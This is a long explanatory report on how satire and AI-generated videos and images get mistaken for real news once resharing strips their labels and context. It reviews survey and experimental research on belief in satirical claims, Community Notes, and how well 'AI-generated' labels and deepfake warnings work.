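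In the simplest case, a video shows an airliner spinning across a wet runway and hitting vehicles, while some workers seem to go under the plane and come out unharmed. On TikTok it was labeled "Contains AI-generated media". Two days later, Lead Stories reports, an X user posted it with a Hindi caption saying that everyone was stunned to see the plane out of control. The X user may simply have believed the video was real, because the TikTok caption, despite the label, described heavy rain on the airport apron and raised the question of how to keep workers safe in bad weather, as though the scene were real.

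Nobody has found the first upload of the giant-wave video, so nobody knows whether it was labeled. Lead Stories found an Instagram copy from March 14, 2026, with an AI label. The account, which focuses on AI, wrote in the caption that the footage was AI-generated and had already drawn about 8.9 million views in a day, so the clip was probably circulating before that account posted it. The account may have been adding context that earlier copies lacked. By October the video was on X with a remark about "how they managed to cross this ocean with medieval technology". The person who posted it there assumed the footage was real without saying so, which is probably more typical of careless sharing than an outright false statement.

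A TikTok account named "by_fake" had the Madrid video online by November 3, the day police cleared a protest camp from the Puerta del Sol square, and some early posts presented it as footage of that square. On November 29, conservative and far-right parties won Spain's general election. Two days later, an X user posted the video as a "time-lapse of Spain reclaiming its squares" and credited the winners with "moving at the speed of results". Lead Stories doesn't report whether the TikTok upload had a label. If it didn't, the account name was the only visible hint that the video was synthetic, and it could easily be lost in resharing. The video still had an invisible watermark, which a detector read as a sign that the clip was made or edited with OpenAI's tools, but that didn't help people scrolling past.

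### Labels that are easy to miss

People can also mistake a synthetic video for a real one when the maker's label is still in place. In the spring of 2025, the TikTok account @smart.feed posted a video in which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, seemed to announce that vehicles made before 2000 would gradually have to leave the roads from June 1. The footage came from a real March 27 speech about American tariffs, but the voice was synthetic.

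*Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, a case study by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes three markers on the original video: a tag under the caption reading "Creator labeled as AI-generated", a credit in the caption to the voice-cloning tool Fish Audio, and a watermark with the tool's name. Most synthetic videos have less disclosure than this, but comments on the labeled TikTok post showed that some viewers still didn't suspect it was fake.

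All three markers described how the audio was made, but none indicated that the policy was invented. The caption suggested that it was real. Czopek (2025), in *Manipulated audio sparks False narrative that Canadian PM announced ban on cars*, quotes the caption as "Mark Carney announces some new Motor vehicle laws what's everyone's thoughts?", followed by the credit. Someone who had never heard of Fish Audio could easily have overlooked the credit, and Czopek describes the AI tag as small. The false policy also resembled a real one, since Canada planned to end sales of new gasoline cars from 2035.

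The video about old cars could have been a malicious fake or a parody too deadpan for viewers to recognize. The account had posted other videos of Carney and of Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, making claims so exaggerated that DFRLab considered them obvious parodies. DFRLab judged the one about old cars more deceptive because it imitated an official announcement. The video's date is also uncertain. DFRLab reported that it was gaining attention the day before the April 28 election, but the earliest copy Czopek found was from May 3.

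The original video had over two million views on TikTok before it disappeared. People had shared it 83,000 times but liked it only 37,000 times, which may mean that many were sharing it as a warning. DFRLab found 18 posts of the video on X. The two most viewed, both from May 4, reached about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. The copies on X lacked the TikTok tag and caption, and one user wrote "Elections have consequences Canada" instead, according to Lead Stories. X users often attached notes explaining that someone had altered the footage.

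Then the claim spread without the video. On May 5 a TikTok commentator known as Grace Unfiltered, who mostly talks about American news, described the new rules to the camera as official policy. Her video got almost four million views, more than either of the big posts on X. Another commentator's retelling got 2.7 million. These videos showed real people repeating the false claim, sincerely or carelessly, and contained no synthetic footage to label or for an AI detector to flag.

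The creator of an October 2026 shark video labeled it as AI-generated but also worked hard to make it look real. The Abyss Archives, an account on several platforms, posted what looked like security camera footage of a huge bull shark beside a dock in Cape Coral, Florida. It had a false date stamp, map coordinates and the words "Dock Cam". The caption said that bull sharks live in the city's canals, which is true of some canals, and asked, "Would you let your kids off that dock?" Lead Stories found the creator's labels on TikTok and Facebook. On Instagram, Meta had applied a label, but viewers had to open a menu and select "about this reel" to see it.

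This video could mislead people even with its label and account name intact. The label was honest about how the video was made, but the caption beside it presented the video as a real event, and most viewers on Instagram would have seen only the caption. The account's name appeared in the corner of the picture as part of the fake camera text, where it could pass for the name of a real collection of footage. The label didn't establish whether the maker meant the video as fiction, and the caption suggests that the maker didn't.

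Markers inside the picture can be just as ineffective. The video of Susan Dell, a philanthropist and wife of computer executive Michael Dell, began as a Halloween joke about aliens. The Instagram account @danielag.ai posted it on October 16 with an AI disclaimer and a Spanish caption that named the generator. A week later, a second account reposted it with a Portuguese caption saying that the video was made with AI and was a "fictional representation" of a conspiracy theory that Dell is descended from reptiles. On October 28, an X user posted the same video with the English comment "OMG, this isn't AI. something broke her!!!"

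Lead Stories points out that both Instagram account names were still visible in the video on X. One was clear and led back to the Portuguese explanation. The other, which ended in ".ai", was blurry. A curious viewer could have found the truth in a minute, but would first have had to doubt the post's claim that the video was not synthetic. That denial is the most suspicious detail in any of these cases, because its author had evidently thought about whether the video was synthetic. The author may have been lying, joking or mistaken.

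### The same video in front of different people

Some of this confusion would have happened even if every label had survived, because the copies reached people the maker didn't have in mind. Language is the most obvious barrier. The Dell video's captions were in Spanish and Portuguese, so many English speakers would have needed a translation to understand them, even in a complete copy.

Viewers who didn't know Russian could miss a strong clue that the Putin video was fake. The September original on TikTok had an AI label and the caption "President Putin gets angry". In December, a Polish user of X shared the clip with the comment that Putin had lost control after seeing on a map that Ukraine had retaken territory. The words in the video don't match that description. In the translation by Lead Stories, the speaker demands an end to the war, asks how many more boys have to die and insists on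 the right to speak the truth. These lines would suit a protester better than Putin, which gave viewers who understood them a good reason to be suspicious. Other viewers saw only a furious man at a podium. The Polish user added laughing and popcorn emojis, so the post may have been a joke too.

DFRLab attributes part of the Carney video's spread to American users alarmed that a neighboring country would adopt such a rule. Neither of the two commentators it names specialized in Canadian news, and their followers were presumably less likely than Canadians to know what the Canadian government had proposed.

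The audience for the video "Trump Gaza" changed in an especially strange way. On February 4, 2025, Trump proposed moving the Palestinians out of Gaza and turning it into the "Riviera of the Middle East". Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, whose Los Angeles company makes commercials partly with AI, were trying out a new video tool at the time. In eight hours they made a video of Gaza as a beach resort with belly dancers, luxury yachts and a golden statue of Trump, set to a song about how "Trump Gaza is finally here".

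Nolan (2025) reports in *Trump Gaza AI video creators say they intended for it to be satire* that Avital at first shared the video only with close friends, who all understood the joke. Vromen posted it online on February 6 and deleted it a few hours later. Nolan mentions no satire label, and friends who knew what the two men thought of the plan didn't need one. On February 25 Trump posted the video on his own network, Truth Social, without explanation. The makers don't know how he got it. NBC10 Boston reports that Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, but nobody has shown that it reached Trump that way.

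Few people can have thought that Gaza already had the video's golden statue of Trump, but resharing changed the attitude the video seemed to express. Among the makers' friends, it was mockery of a plan that Avital called a "megalomaniac idea". On the president's account, it looked like an advertisement for the plan. Avital told the *Guardian*, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post reprinted, that with satire "it depends what context you bring to it", and that here there was none. An "AI-generated" label would not have supplied the missing context, which was who was joking and about whom.

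The makers' account should be treated with caution because they gave it after the video had drawn widespread condemnation, when calling it satire was convenient. Vromen also told NBC News that the future in the video looked a "gazillion times better" than Gaza's present, though he denied wanting to make propaganda. The satire may have been more affectionate than Avital's description implies, in which case Trump misread it less badly. Trump's reason for posting the video is unknown. He may have missed the mockery, or noticed it and liked the video anyway.

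In BBC News' *Creator of viral AI Trump Gaza video warns of possible dangers*, Avital warned about how convincing AI fakes can be, although that was not really the problem with his own video. He went further in Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*, calling for a ban on the use of AI for political purposes, which would presumably have covered his video.

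## How many people believe claims that began as satire, and why?

Surveys come closer to measuring belief than the kangaroo video's view counts, which can't show how many people believed it. In the most thorough survey, an average of 7 percent of participants said they were certain that a widely shared claim from satire was true, and some of them probably answered insincerely.

### What 48 satirical claims looked like without the jokes

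*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) uses data from a survey that the researchers' team designed to study political misperceptions in general. They turned to satire because so many of the false stories they were collecting were satirical. The polling company YouGov questioned a panel of Americans in 12 waves, one every two weeks for six months in 2019. Before each wave, the researchers used Facebook data to find the political stories with the most likes, shares and comments, chose ten false ones, and summarized each in a plain statement. Of the 120 falsehoods, 48 came from satirical sites and 72 from other sources.

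Participants saw plain paraphrases of the satirical claims instead of the original satire, without a source, a picture or any sign of a joke. For example, the headline "Confronted With Details Of Green New Deal, Ocasio-Cortez Claims Not To Speak ..." became a statement that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions about her climate plan. Participants rated each statement on a four-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

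The survey therefore measured belief in claims, and it can't show how often people mistake an *Onion* article for news. Some participants may have heard a claim from a friend, and others may have first seen it in the survey. The survey imitates context loss well, because a bare statement is roughly what remains after someone repeats a satirical story as news. It may also exaggerate belief, as Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge, because a sober summary can sound more plausible than the original joke.

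| | Claims from satire | Other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 48 | 72 |
| Average share answering "definitely true" | 7% | 9% |
| Range across claims | Under 3% to about 16% | Under 3% to about 20% |
| Average rating (1 = definitely false, 4 = definitely true) | 2.35 | 2.41 |

After adjustment for participants' characteristics and other factors, satirical claims scored 0.07 points lower than the others, a statistically clear but tiny difference. Both average ratings were close to the middle of the scale, 2.5, so participants as a group were not confidently rejecting either kind of claim. Only 7 percent of answers were at the top of the scale, so an average of 2.35 is possible only if at least another fifth were one step below it. Counting only the people who were certain therefore leaves out a larger group who thought the claim was more likely true than false.

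On the other hand, some people answer "definitely true" only to show support for their party. To estimate how many, the researchers looked at a similar survey they had run after the 2020 election, which included false statements they had invented. Between 2 and 5 percent of participants called each of these "definitely true", with an average of 4 percent. The share of "definitely true" answers was therefore only about three percentage points higher for the average satirical claim than for the average invented one. The comparison is rough because the surveys took place more than a year apart.

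Some claims were believed by far more people than average. *The Babylon Bee*, a conservative satire site, had published a made-up quotation in which Representative Ilhan Omar asked why Israelis "insist on being Jews" if Israel was so innocent. In the survey, the claim was that Omar had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. About 20 percent of Republicans and 7 percent of Democrats were certain that she had said this. The survey's wording is less silly than the joke, which may partly explain why people believed it.

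The researchers had already described the survey to general readers in 2019, in an article republished by Ohio State News as *Too many people think satirical news is real*. At least 15 percent of Republicans confidently believed eight of the 23 falsehoods that came from *The Babylon Bee*. Democrats were more likely to believe the nine from *The Onion*, and almost one in eight was certain that the White House counselor Kellyanne Conway had questioned the value of the rule of law. The survey never told respondents where the claims came from, so it can't support the article's description of believers as failing to recognize that *The Babylon Bee* is satire.

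These percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how many Americans believe satirical claims. The panel started with 1,204 people, but the final analysis covers only 480. It leaves out everyone who didn't identify as a Democrat or a Republican, and everyone with missing answers, including people who skipped the last wave. Nearly half of those remaining were 60 or older. The survey also covered only popular stories. Even the least popular had more than 13,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook, so the results provide little evidence about satire that few people see.

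### Who believed the satirical claims

Most traits associated with believing falsehoods in general were also associated with believing satirical ones, though often more weakly. The table shows the seven factors whose relationship with belief differed between the two.

| Factor | Link with belief in falsehoods overall | Difference for claims from satire |
|---|---|---|
| Being a Republican | More belief than among Democrats | Smaller gap between the parties |
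| Claim would help the participant's party | More belief | Less belief than in neutral claims |
| Trust in one's own intuition about facts | More belief | Weaker link |
| View that truth is political | More belief | Weaker link |
| Tendency to believe in conspiracies | More belief | Weaker link |
| Online news use | No clear link | Slightly less belief |
| Facebook engagement with the story | More belief | Stronger link |

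Neither age nor time spent on social media made a clear difference, although Poulsen and colleagues had thought younger people might be easier to mislead with satire.

The second row is the most surprising. People usually accept convenient falsehoods more readily than neutral ones, and participants in this survey did too, except when the falsehood came from satire. The researchers suggest that people find jokes against their opponents funnier and so dismiss them as just jokes. But the survey had removed the jokes from the claims, which weakens this explanation. Perhaps many participants had seen the originals on Facebook, or perhaps satirical claims that help one side are so exaggerated that even a plain summary sounds wrong.

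The smaller gap between the parties is easier to misread. Half of the non-satirical falsehoods favored Republicans and only 15 percent favored Democrats, while the satirical ones were split almost evenly. The analysis adjusted for whether a claim helped the participant's party, so this imbalance shouldn't explain the whole difference, but the satirical and non-satirical claims that participants judged were still rather different.

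### Two audiences for Stephen Colbert

A person can know that something is comedy and still misunderstand whom it mocks. On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative TV host and almost never broke character. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 American communication students a three-minute clip of Colbert interviewing Amy Goodman, the liberal host of the news program *Democracy Now!*. He introduced her as a "super liberal lefty", told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong, and defended embedding reporters with troops in Iraq.

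The students then rated how much they agreed with statements about him, such as that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals. The more conservative the students were, the more likely they were to think that he meant it, that he disliked liberal views and that he was personally conservative. They were also somewhat more likely to think he was a Republican, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny.

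Unfamiliarity with the show can't explain much of this, because about 95 percent of the students said they watched it at least sometimes. Political views accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in how sincere students thought Colbert was. Women were much more likely than men to think he meant what he said, a difference that LaMarre and colleagues don't explain. It was as large as the difference between students about four steps apart on the seven-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative".

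Many news reports said the study showed that conservatives didn't realize Colbert was joking. In an interview with WNYC Studios, LaMarre called this a widespread misinterpretation. Conservatives understood that he was parodying a conservative, she said, but believed that liberals were the real target. Maggie Gallagher, who led a group opposed to gay marriage, gave a good example after Colbert parodied one of its ads. She wrote that she had always suspected him of "pretending to pretend to be a conservative". (She may have been joking too.)

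The study is well known, but its evidence is limited. Everyone saw the same clip, so the results are correlations, and the participants were all students at one university. The study also didn't test whether liberals would make the opposite mistake with a conservative satirist playing a liberal. LaMarre told WNYC Studios that she hadn't found one who stayed in character well enough. The students' opinions of embedded reporting tended to match the opinion they thought Colbert held, so misreading the joke may have strengthened what they already believed.

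### Why people take satire literally

Understanding a satirical story takes background knowledge that its author doesn't supply. In 2019 *The Onion* published a story in which John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, called an attack on two Saudi oil tankers "an attack on all Americans". The joke depends on knowing that Bolton was famously eager for military action. To someone who doesn't know this, the quote reads like the strong statements officials often make after an attack. Readers may also not know the publisher. Lead Stories' *Satire Policy* says the site checks satire partly because some foreign journalists have never heard of *The Onion*, as happened at the *Beijing Evening News*.

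Evidence that knowledge protects people is mixed. In the 2019 survey, people with more interest in politics believed fewer falsehoods, and those who read more online news were slightly less likely to believe satirical ones. But people who got more of their news from television, radio and print believed falsehoods slightly more often. Satirical articles imitate the news, so they might be more convincing to people who are used to it. All these measures rely on people's own reports of their habits, which are often inaccurate.

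Written satire gives readers fewer cues than a performance does because it has no audience laughing at the punchline. The main clue in the text is its absurdity. *Fake or Real?* (2020), a study of satirical news in Arabic, notes that readers are especially likely to miss such clues when a post leaves out the source.

Absurdity is also a weaker clue when real politics is strange. Poulsen and colleagues mention the *Washington Post*'s count of more than 30,000 false or misleading claims by Donald Trump during his first term, along with the outrage both parties now routinely express about each other. A reader used to this might not find an outrageous quotation suspicious. This is plausible and fits Poe's law, but the researchers didn't measure how absurd each claim was, so their results can't show how much absurdity matters. Some satire is probably too absurd to be mistaken for fact in any political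 climate. Poulsen and colleagues doubt that anyone would be expected to believe a story in which Trump punched a baby he had mistaken for a member of Antifa.

Partisanship shaped how the students interpreted Colbert, but people in the survey resisted satirical claims that suited their party, although not everyone did, as the result for Omar shows. This difference may be because viewers of Colbert have to decide what he really thinks, and can avoid the discomfort of being mocked by deciding that he is secretly on their side. People who read that Omar said something only have to decide whether she said it.

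Repetition may make a satirical claim more believable once people no longer recognize it as a joke. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the survey, belief rose with the number of likes, shares and comments the original story had on Facebook, and it rose faster for satire than for other stories. People usually believed satire less, but this difference disappeared at around 50,000 likes, shares and comments. Repetition could explain this pattern, and so could the tendency to trust what is popular. It is also possible that believable jokes attract more clicks, in which case satirical sites make more money from jokes that people can mistake for news.

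Poulsen and colleagues offered most of these mechanisms as reasons to expect satire to differ from other falsehoods, but did not test them. Several can also contribute to a single misreading. For example, a reader might believe a claim because they don't know the source, have seen the claim three times and already dislike the politician it is about. Nobody has worked out how much each factor contributes.

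### People who share a joke may just be enjoying it

Likes and shares don't record what a person thought, so they are a poor measure of belief, though a convenient one because platforms already count them. *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, a doctoral thesis by the sociologist Berriche (2024) on how French social media users respond to false news, begins with an invented scene that illustrates this. A woman shares a post claiming that champagne protects people from Covid, and almost all her friends respond with laughing emojis. Another woman dislikes a conspiracy video so much that she tries to mute it, but accidentally "likes" it.

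Berriche then studied what people wrote under real posts. She collected Facebook posts containing links that users had reported as false, so her material included jokes and some accurate news. She classified 40,000 comments from these posts by hand to find what she calls *points d'arrêt*, or "stopping points", in which somebody interrupts a conversation to disagree, correct or criticize. She used the results to train software, which then searched more than 400,000 comments for stopping points.

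Such challenges made up 6.8 percent of the comments on humor pages and 15.1 percent of those on general entertainment pages. One might expect more objections on humor pages if people there had taken the posts literally. Most of those who did object understood that the post was a parody and were complaining about something else. Berriche explains differences like this by each page's unwritten rules. On a humor page, a serious correction spoils the mood, so people reply with irony or play along as if the story were true.

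This is good evidence that many people who comment on satire know it's a joke, but it doesn't give a percentage. Someone who comments "I knew it!" could be playing along or could have been fooled, and the lack of an objection doesn't show which. Most users write nothing, and Berriche found that those who do object are a very active minority who tend to be young, educated and political. The jokes she studied were also still on humor pages, which gave readers context. The same "I knew it!" is much more likely to be sincere when the joke has been reshared in a neighborhood group.

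Satire supplied 40 percent of the falsehoods in the 2019 survey because the researchers chose stories by Facebook engagement, and satire gets many likes from people who know it is a joke. The figure therefore reflects how popular satire was among viral political falsehoods, not the share of deceived Americans who were fooled by satire.

### How much misinformation is misread satire?

No reliable estimate exists of how many people believe claims that began as satire. Many large collections of fact-checks can't provide one because they don't count satire separately. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzes 214,646 fact-checks in 51 languages, published between January 2019 and April 2024. It groups the fact-checkers' many ratings into false (76.3 percent), not clear (19.4 percent) and true (4.3 percent), which doesn't show how many of the false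 claims began as satire.

Other datasets include satire in ways that make it hard to count the misreadings. *FakeCovid* (2020), a collection of fact-checks about Covid-19, has a category called "Labelled Satire" for anything that its creator and a wider audience labeled as satire, "whether this label is inaccurate or not". The category therefore mixes genuine satire with false claims whose creators used the label as cover. *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (2018) deliberately kept satire in its sample of misinformation, for much the same reasons that Wardle gave for keeping it on her list. That is sensible for a study of how false claims spread, but it doesn't help to distinguish satire from lies.

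X's Community Notes program comes closer to counting misread jokes. Volunteers propose notes explaining what is wrong with a post, and X displays the notes that raters with differing views find helpful. The form for proposing a note asks why the post may be misleading. A screenshot in *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the program's original name, shows that one option is "a joke or satire that might be misinterpreted as a fact". The form also asks whether few or many people would believe the message if it spread widely.

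*Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform* (2021) counted the reasons volunteers gave for their judgments of tweets in the program's early days. Satire made up 3 percent of the reasons for calling a tweet misleading, far behind factual errors at 32 percent and missing context at 30 percent. It also made up 12 percent of the reasons for calling a tweet *not* misleading. Since 90 percent of the notes were about misleading tweets, volunteers probably cited satire more often to call a tweet misleading than to defend it.

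The 3 percent figure is the closest thing to a direct estimate, but it is weak because it measures what volunteers in a small program more than five years ago expected other people to misunderstand. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), who followed 40,078 posts from 2023 in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, say they can't estimate how many misleading posts never get a note. They found that notes about misleading satire and altered media were associated with especially large drops in reposting. People may have stopped sharing the satire once they learned it was a joke, but this is only a correlation, and a note could also put off people who already knew the posts were jokes and enjoyed them.

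All these counts depend on what fact-checkers chose to check. Snopes says it covers whatever the largest part of its audience is asking about, which often includes satire, even when the story is ridiculous and clearly labeled. A rise in its satire checks could mean that more people were confused or that one joke had become famous. The counts also depend on which ratings are available. Snopes's founder, David Mikkelson, told Poynter (2018) that Facebook's fact-checking tool then had no way to mark an item as satire, so a count of its ratings from that period would miss the satire.

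Volunteers are selective too. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 English-language posts for which at least five X users had requested a note, and found that only a little over half received one. Posts about entertainment or finance were more likely to get a note, and political posts less likely. If the same preferences apply to jokes, political satire, the kind researchers worry about most, would be underrepresented in the data.

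Software now makes some of these choices. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI system that writes Community Notes. The system was instructed to leave a joke alone if commenters treated it as one and showed no strong signs of misunderstanding it. This rule is good for satirists and keeps many harmless jokes out of the count. But the people who comment on the original post are often the ones who understand it, so the system could leave a joke without a note while screenshots of it were fooling people elsewhere.

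## Do labels and warnings stop people from being misled?

In experiments, labeling satire that has lost its context usually does some good, but how much depends on what the label is meant to prevent. Suppose the park bench story had reached the neighborhood group with a notice that the *Harbor Gull* publishes satire. One neighbor might overlook the notice and believe that the mayor wants to charge for benches. Another might know the story is false and share it anyway because it is funny. A third might get the joke and still think a little worse of the mayor. Because a label can change one of these outcomes without changing the others, researchers measure all three: whether people believe a claim, whether they share it, and whether it influences them even though they know it is fiction.

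### Saying that the source publishes humor

The most encouraging evidence for satirists comes from two experiments published in 2019 by Garrett and Poulsen, who also worked on the survey of 48 satirical claims. They tested three flags on false political posts like those people see on Facebook. The flags said that fact-checkers disputed the post, that other users disputed it, or that its publisher described itself as a source of humor.

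In the smaller experiment, researchers asked 218 people about their beliefs both before and after showing them a post. People who saw a flag from fact-checkers or other users believed the falsehood as much as before and were still willing to share it. People who saw the humor flag were more likely to change their minds and less willing to share the post. The other experiment, with 610 people, produced the same pattern.

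A plausible reason for the difference is that "Disputed" implies that two sides disagree, so readers can pick the side they like, while "This publisher writes humor" explains why the false story exists without accusing anyone of lying or being fooled.

The evidence that the humor flag worked is stronger than the evidence that the other two failed. Much larger later experiments, described below, found that a label citing fact-checkers does reduce belief somewhat. Garrett and Poulsen could easily have missed an effect of that size, because they had only 218 people divided among several groups. Nobody else seems to have repeated their comparison. The closest later study, *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), gave false posts a warning from the platform, other users, an AI tool or fact-checkers, but it had no humor label. A satire label therefore probably works, but it is less certain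 that it works better than a fact-check label.

### Saying that an image is AI-generated, or that it could mislead

The largest experiments on labels for synthetic media compare process labels, such as "AI-Generated", with harm labels, such as "False". In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated image. Journalists or fact-checkers had identified all the images as misleading. The images included one of Eliot Higgins's Midjourney pictures, so at least some of the material started out as honest fiction.

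Some participants saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a small banner under the image. They said how likely they were to share the post, "like" it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did an unrelated task, to take their minds off the label, before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

In October 2023, 3,223 people saw either no label or one of four labels based on wording that platforms already used. In December, the researchers ran a more systematic version with another 4,356 people, combining statements about how the image was made with a warning that it "could mislead people". The table shows how much some of the labels lowered belief compared with no label.

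| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "False", citing fact-checkers | October | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| "Manipulated" | October | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Altered and could mislead | December | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | December | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

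A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Expressing an effect in standard deviations shows how large it is compared with how much people's answers already differ. If the answers of people who saw the unlabeled post follow a bell curve, about 50 percent of them are more skeptical than the person in the middle. A change of −0.14 standard deviations would move that person to a point where only about 44 percent are more skeptical, and a change of −0.34 would lower that to about 37 percent. These effects are real, but most people who were inclined to believe a post would still be inclined to believe it.

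The two rows from December show the strongest effects, but the experiments used different sets of posts, so comparisons between them are rough. Within the December experiment, the statement about AI lowered belief by 0.18 on average and the warning about misleading people lowered it by 0.14, so harm labels have no clear advantage for reducing belief. Using both together helped, but by no more than the sum of their separate effects.

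The labels differed more in how they affected sharing. "AI-Generated" changed people's stated willingness to share by only −0.04 in October and −0.07 in December, and neither change was statistically significant. In October, all three labels that didn't mention AI made people less willing to share, "like" or look into the post. The differences between labels were smaller in December, so the evidence that harm labels discourage sharing comes mostly from the October experiment.

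People might believe a labeled post less but be just as willing to share it because, as Wittenberg and colleagues point out, accuracy is only one reason for sharing, along with personal relevance and entertainment. People can't tell from the words "AI-generated" whether a claim is false or whether passing it on could do harm. Someone who finds a picture of a president's arrest funny has no reason to find it less funny after learning that software made it. This explanation is an interpretation, since the experiments didn't ask people why they would share the post.

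That result is both good and bad for satire. Wittenberg and colleagues note that a process label works as intended if the goal is to inform viewers without changing what they do, which is presumably what most makers of labeled fiction want. But if people keep sharing an item as readily as before, there are just as many chances for its label to be lost.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether AI labels reduce engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which a label made no significant difference to participants' self-reported engagement. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines how platforms label synthetic media, cites two newer studies in which engagement fell, and warns that creators could respond by not disclosing their use of AI.

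The effects are probably smaller outside a survey. Participants looked at one post instead of a crowded feed, and even then some said they hadn't noticed the banner at first. All the images were misleading, so the experiments didn't test how labels affect responses to AI-generated pictures that illustrate something true.

### What labels do to everything that has none

When some false posts have a label, people tend to trust unlabeled posts more than they otherwise would, apparently because they assume those posts have passed a check. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020.

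When fact-checkers label some of the false posts in a feed, it is reasonable to trust the unlabeled posts a bit more. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, 40 of them false, and fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 unlabeled posts, 20 are false, so the risk that an unlabeled post is false has dropped from 40 percent to 25 percent. But readers who trust unlabeled posts more will also trust the 20 false posts that the fact-checkers missed more. Because the added trust is reasonable, it makes sense that it persists after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work.

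The same reasoning fails for AI labels, because a genuine picture can accompany an invented story. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the European Union. Participants judged whether the claims in social media posts were true. The posts contained true or false claims and AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

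The researchers had hoped that the presence of labels might make people think harder about every post. Instead, participants seemed to treat the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true:

- They were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but only slightly. They judged 84.9 percent of these correctly with a label and 82.1 percent without one.
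- They were worse at accepting true claims with AI images.
- They were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images.
- They were no better or worse at judging true claims with human-made images.

Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a measure where zero means guessing, the average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The true claims with AI images were also somewhat artificial, because the researchers couldn't find enough real examples and instead rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true.

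The harm to judgments of human-made images matters a lot for satire, because much of the satire that people mistake for news doesn't involve AI. The stolen story about a huge Trump rally in Chicago used a real photograph of Live Aid, and the man hopping on his bandaged leg in Baghdad was a real actor. A platform that labels AI images correctly would label neither, and some users would find the missing label reassuring. Satire labels presumably carry the same risk. If a platform labels *The Onion* but misses the *Harbor Gull*, the *Gull*'s headlines may look more like news than they did before.

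Participants continued to rely on the labels when some were wrong. This is consistent with the researchers' focus groups, whose 18 participants doubted that platforms could apply labels reliably but still considered them a useful way to avoid deception.

Warnings can also have the opposite side effect and make people doubt everything. Which side effect occurs may depend on the kind of warning. A label on one item implies that unlabeled items are fine, while a general reminder that fakes exist gives people a reason to doubt genuine material too. The next set of experiments tested both kinds.

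### Knowing that a video is fake and using it anyway

Information often keeps affecting people's judgments after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this continued influence, and they studied it in written reports long before deepfakes. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people kept using retracted information in their reasoning even when they remembered the retraction well. A detailed warning about this tendency reduced it more than a general reminder that the media don't always check facts.

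Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, applied the idea to video in three experiments. In the two American experiments, participants read about John Carter, an invented local official, and watched a one-minute video in which he appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor and swapped in another man's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. The British experiment used a two-minute AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

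Before watching the deepfaked confession, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In one American experiment, others read only a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings included a short explanation of what a deepfake is. Afterward, participants rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 ("definitely yes"). A fake confession is no evidence of guilt or innocence, so a viewer who disregarded it should have answered near 0.

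| Average rating of guilt | US, 2022 (175 people) | US, 2023 (275 people) | UK, 2024 (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.40 | −0.29 | Not tested |
| Real video, no warning | Not tested | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Deepfake, warned and believed it was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Without a warning, the deepfake in the 2023 experiment was about as damaging as the real video, averaging 2.14. The specific warning lowered that average to 0.62, which removed a little over 60 percent of the gap between the deepfake and the control group, but the deepfake still had considerable influence.

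The bottom row of the table includes only people who saw a warning and afterward said they thought the video was fake. (In 2023 this group includes people who had seen only the general warning.) The averages don't show how divided these people were. When participants explained their answers, about half of this group (64 of 129 people across the three experiments) said that Carter or Palmer was guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason, compared with 10 to 12 percent of the control groups.

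The general warning lowered the average guilt rating to 0.73, almost as low as the specific warning did, without making people more likely to think that this particular video was fake. It also lowered ratings for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that platforms should avoid general warnings because they make people doubt all videos. The specific warning is also risky if someone puts it on the wrong video. When the researchers attached it to the genuine recording, many viewers came to think that the recording was fake.

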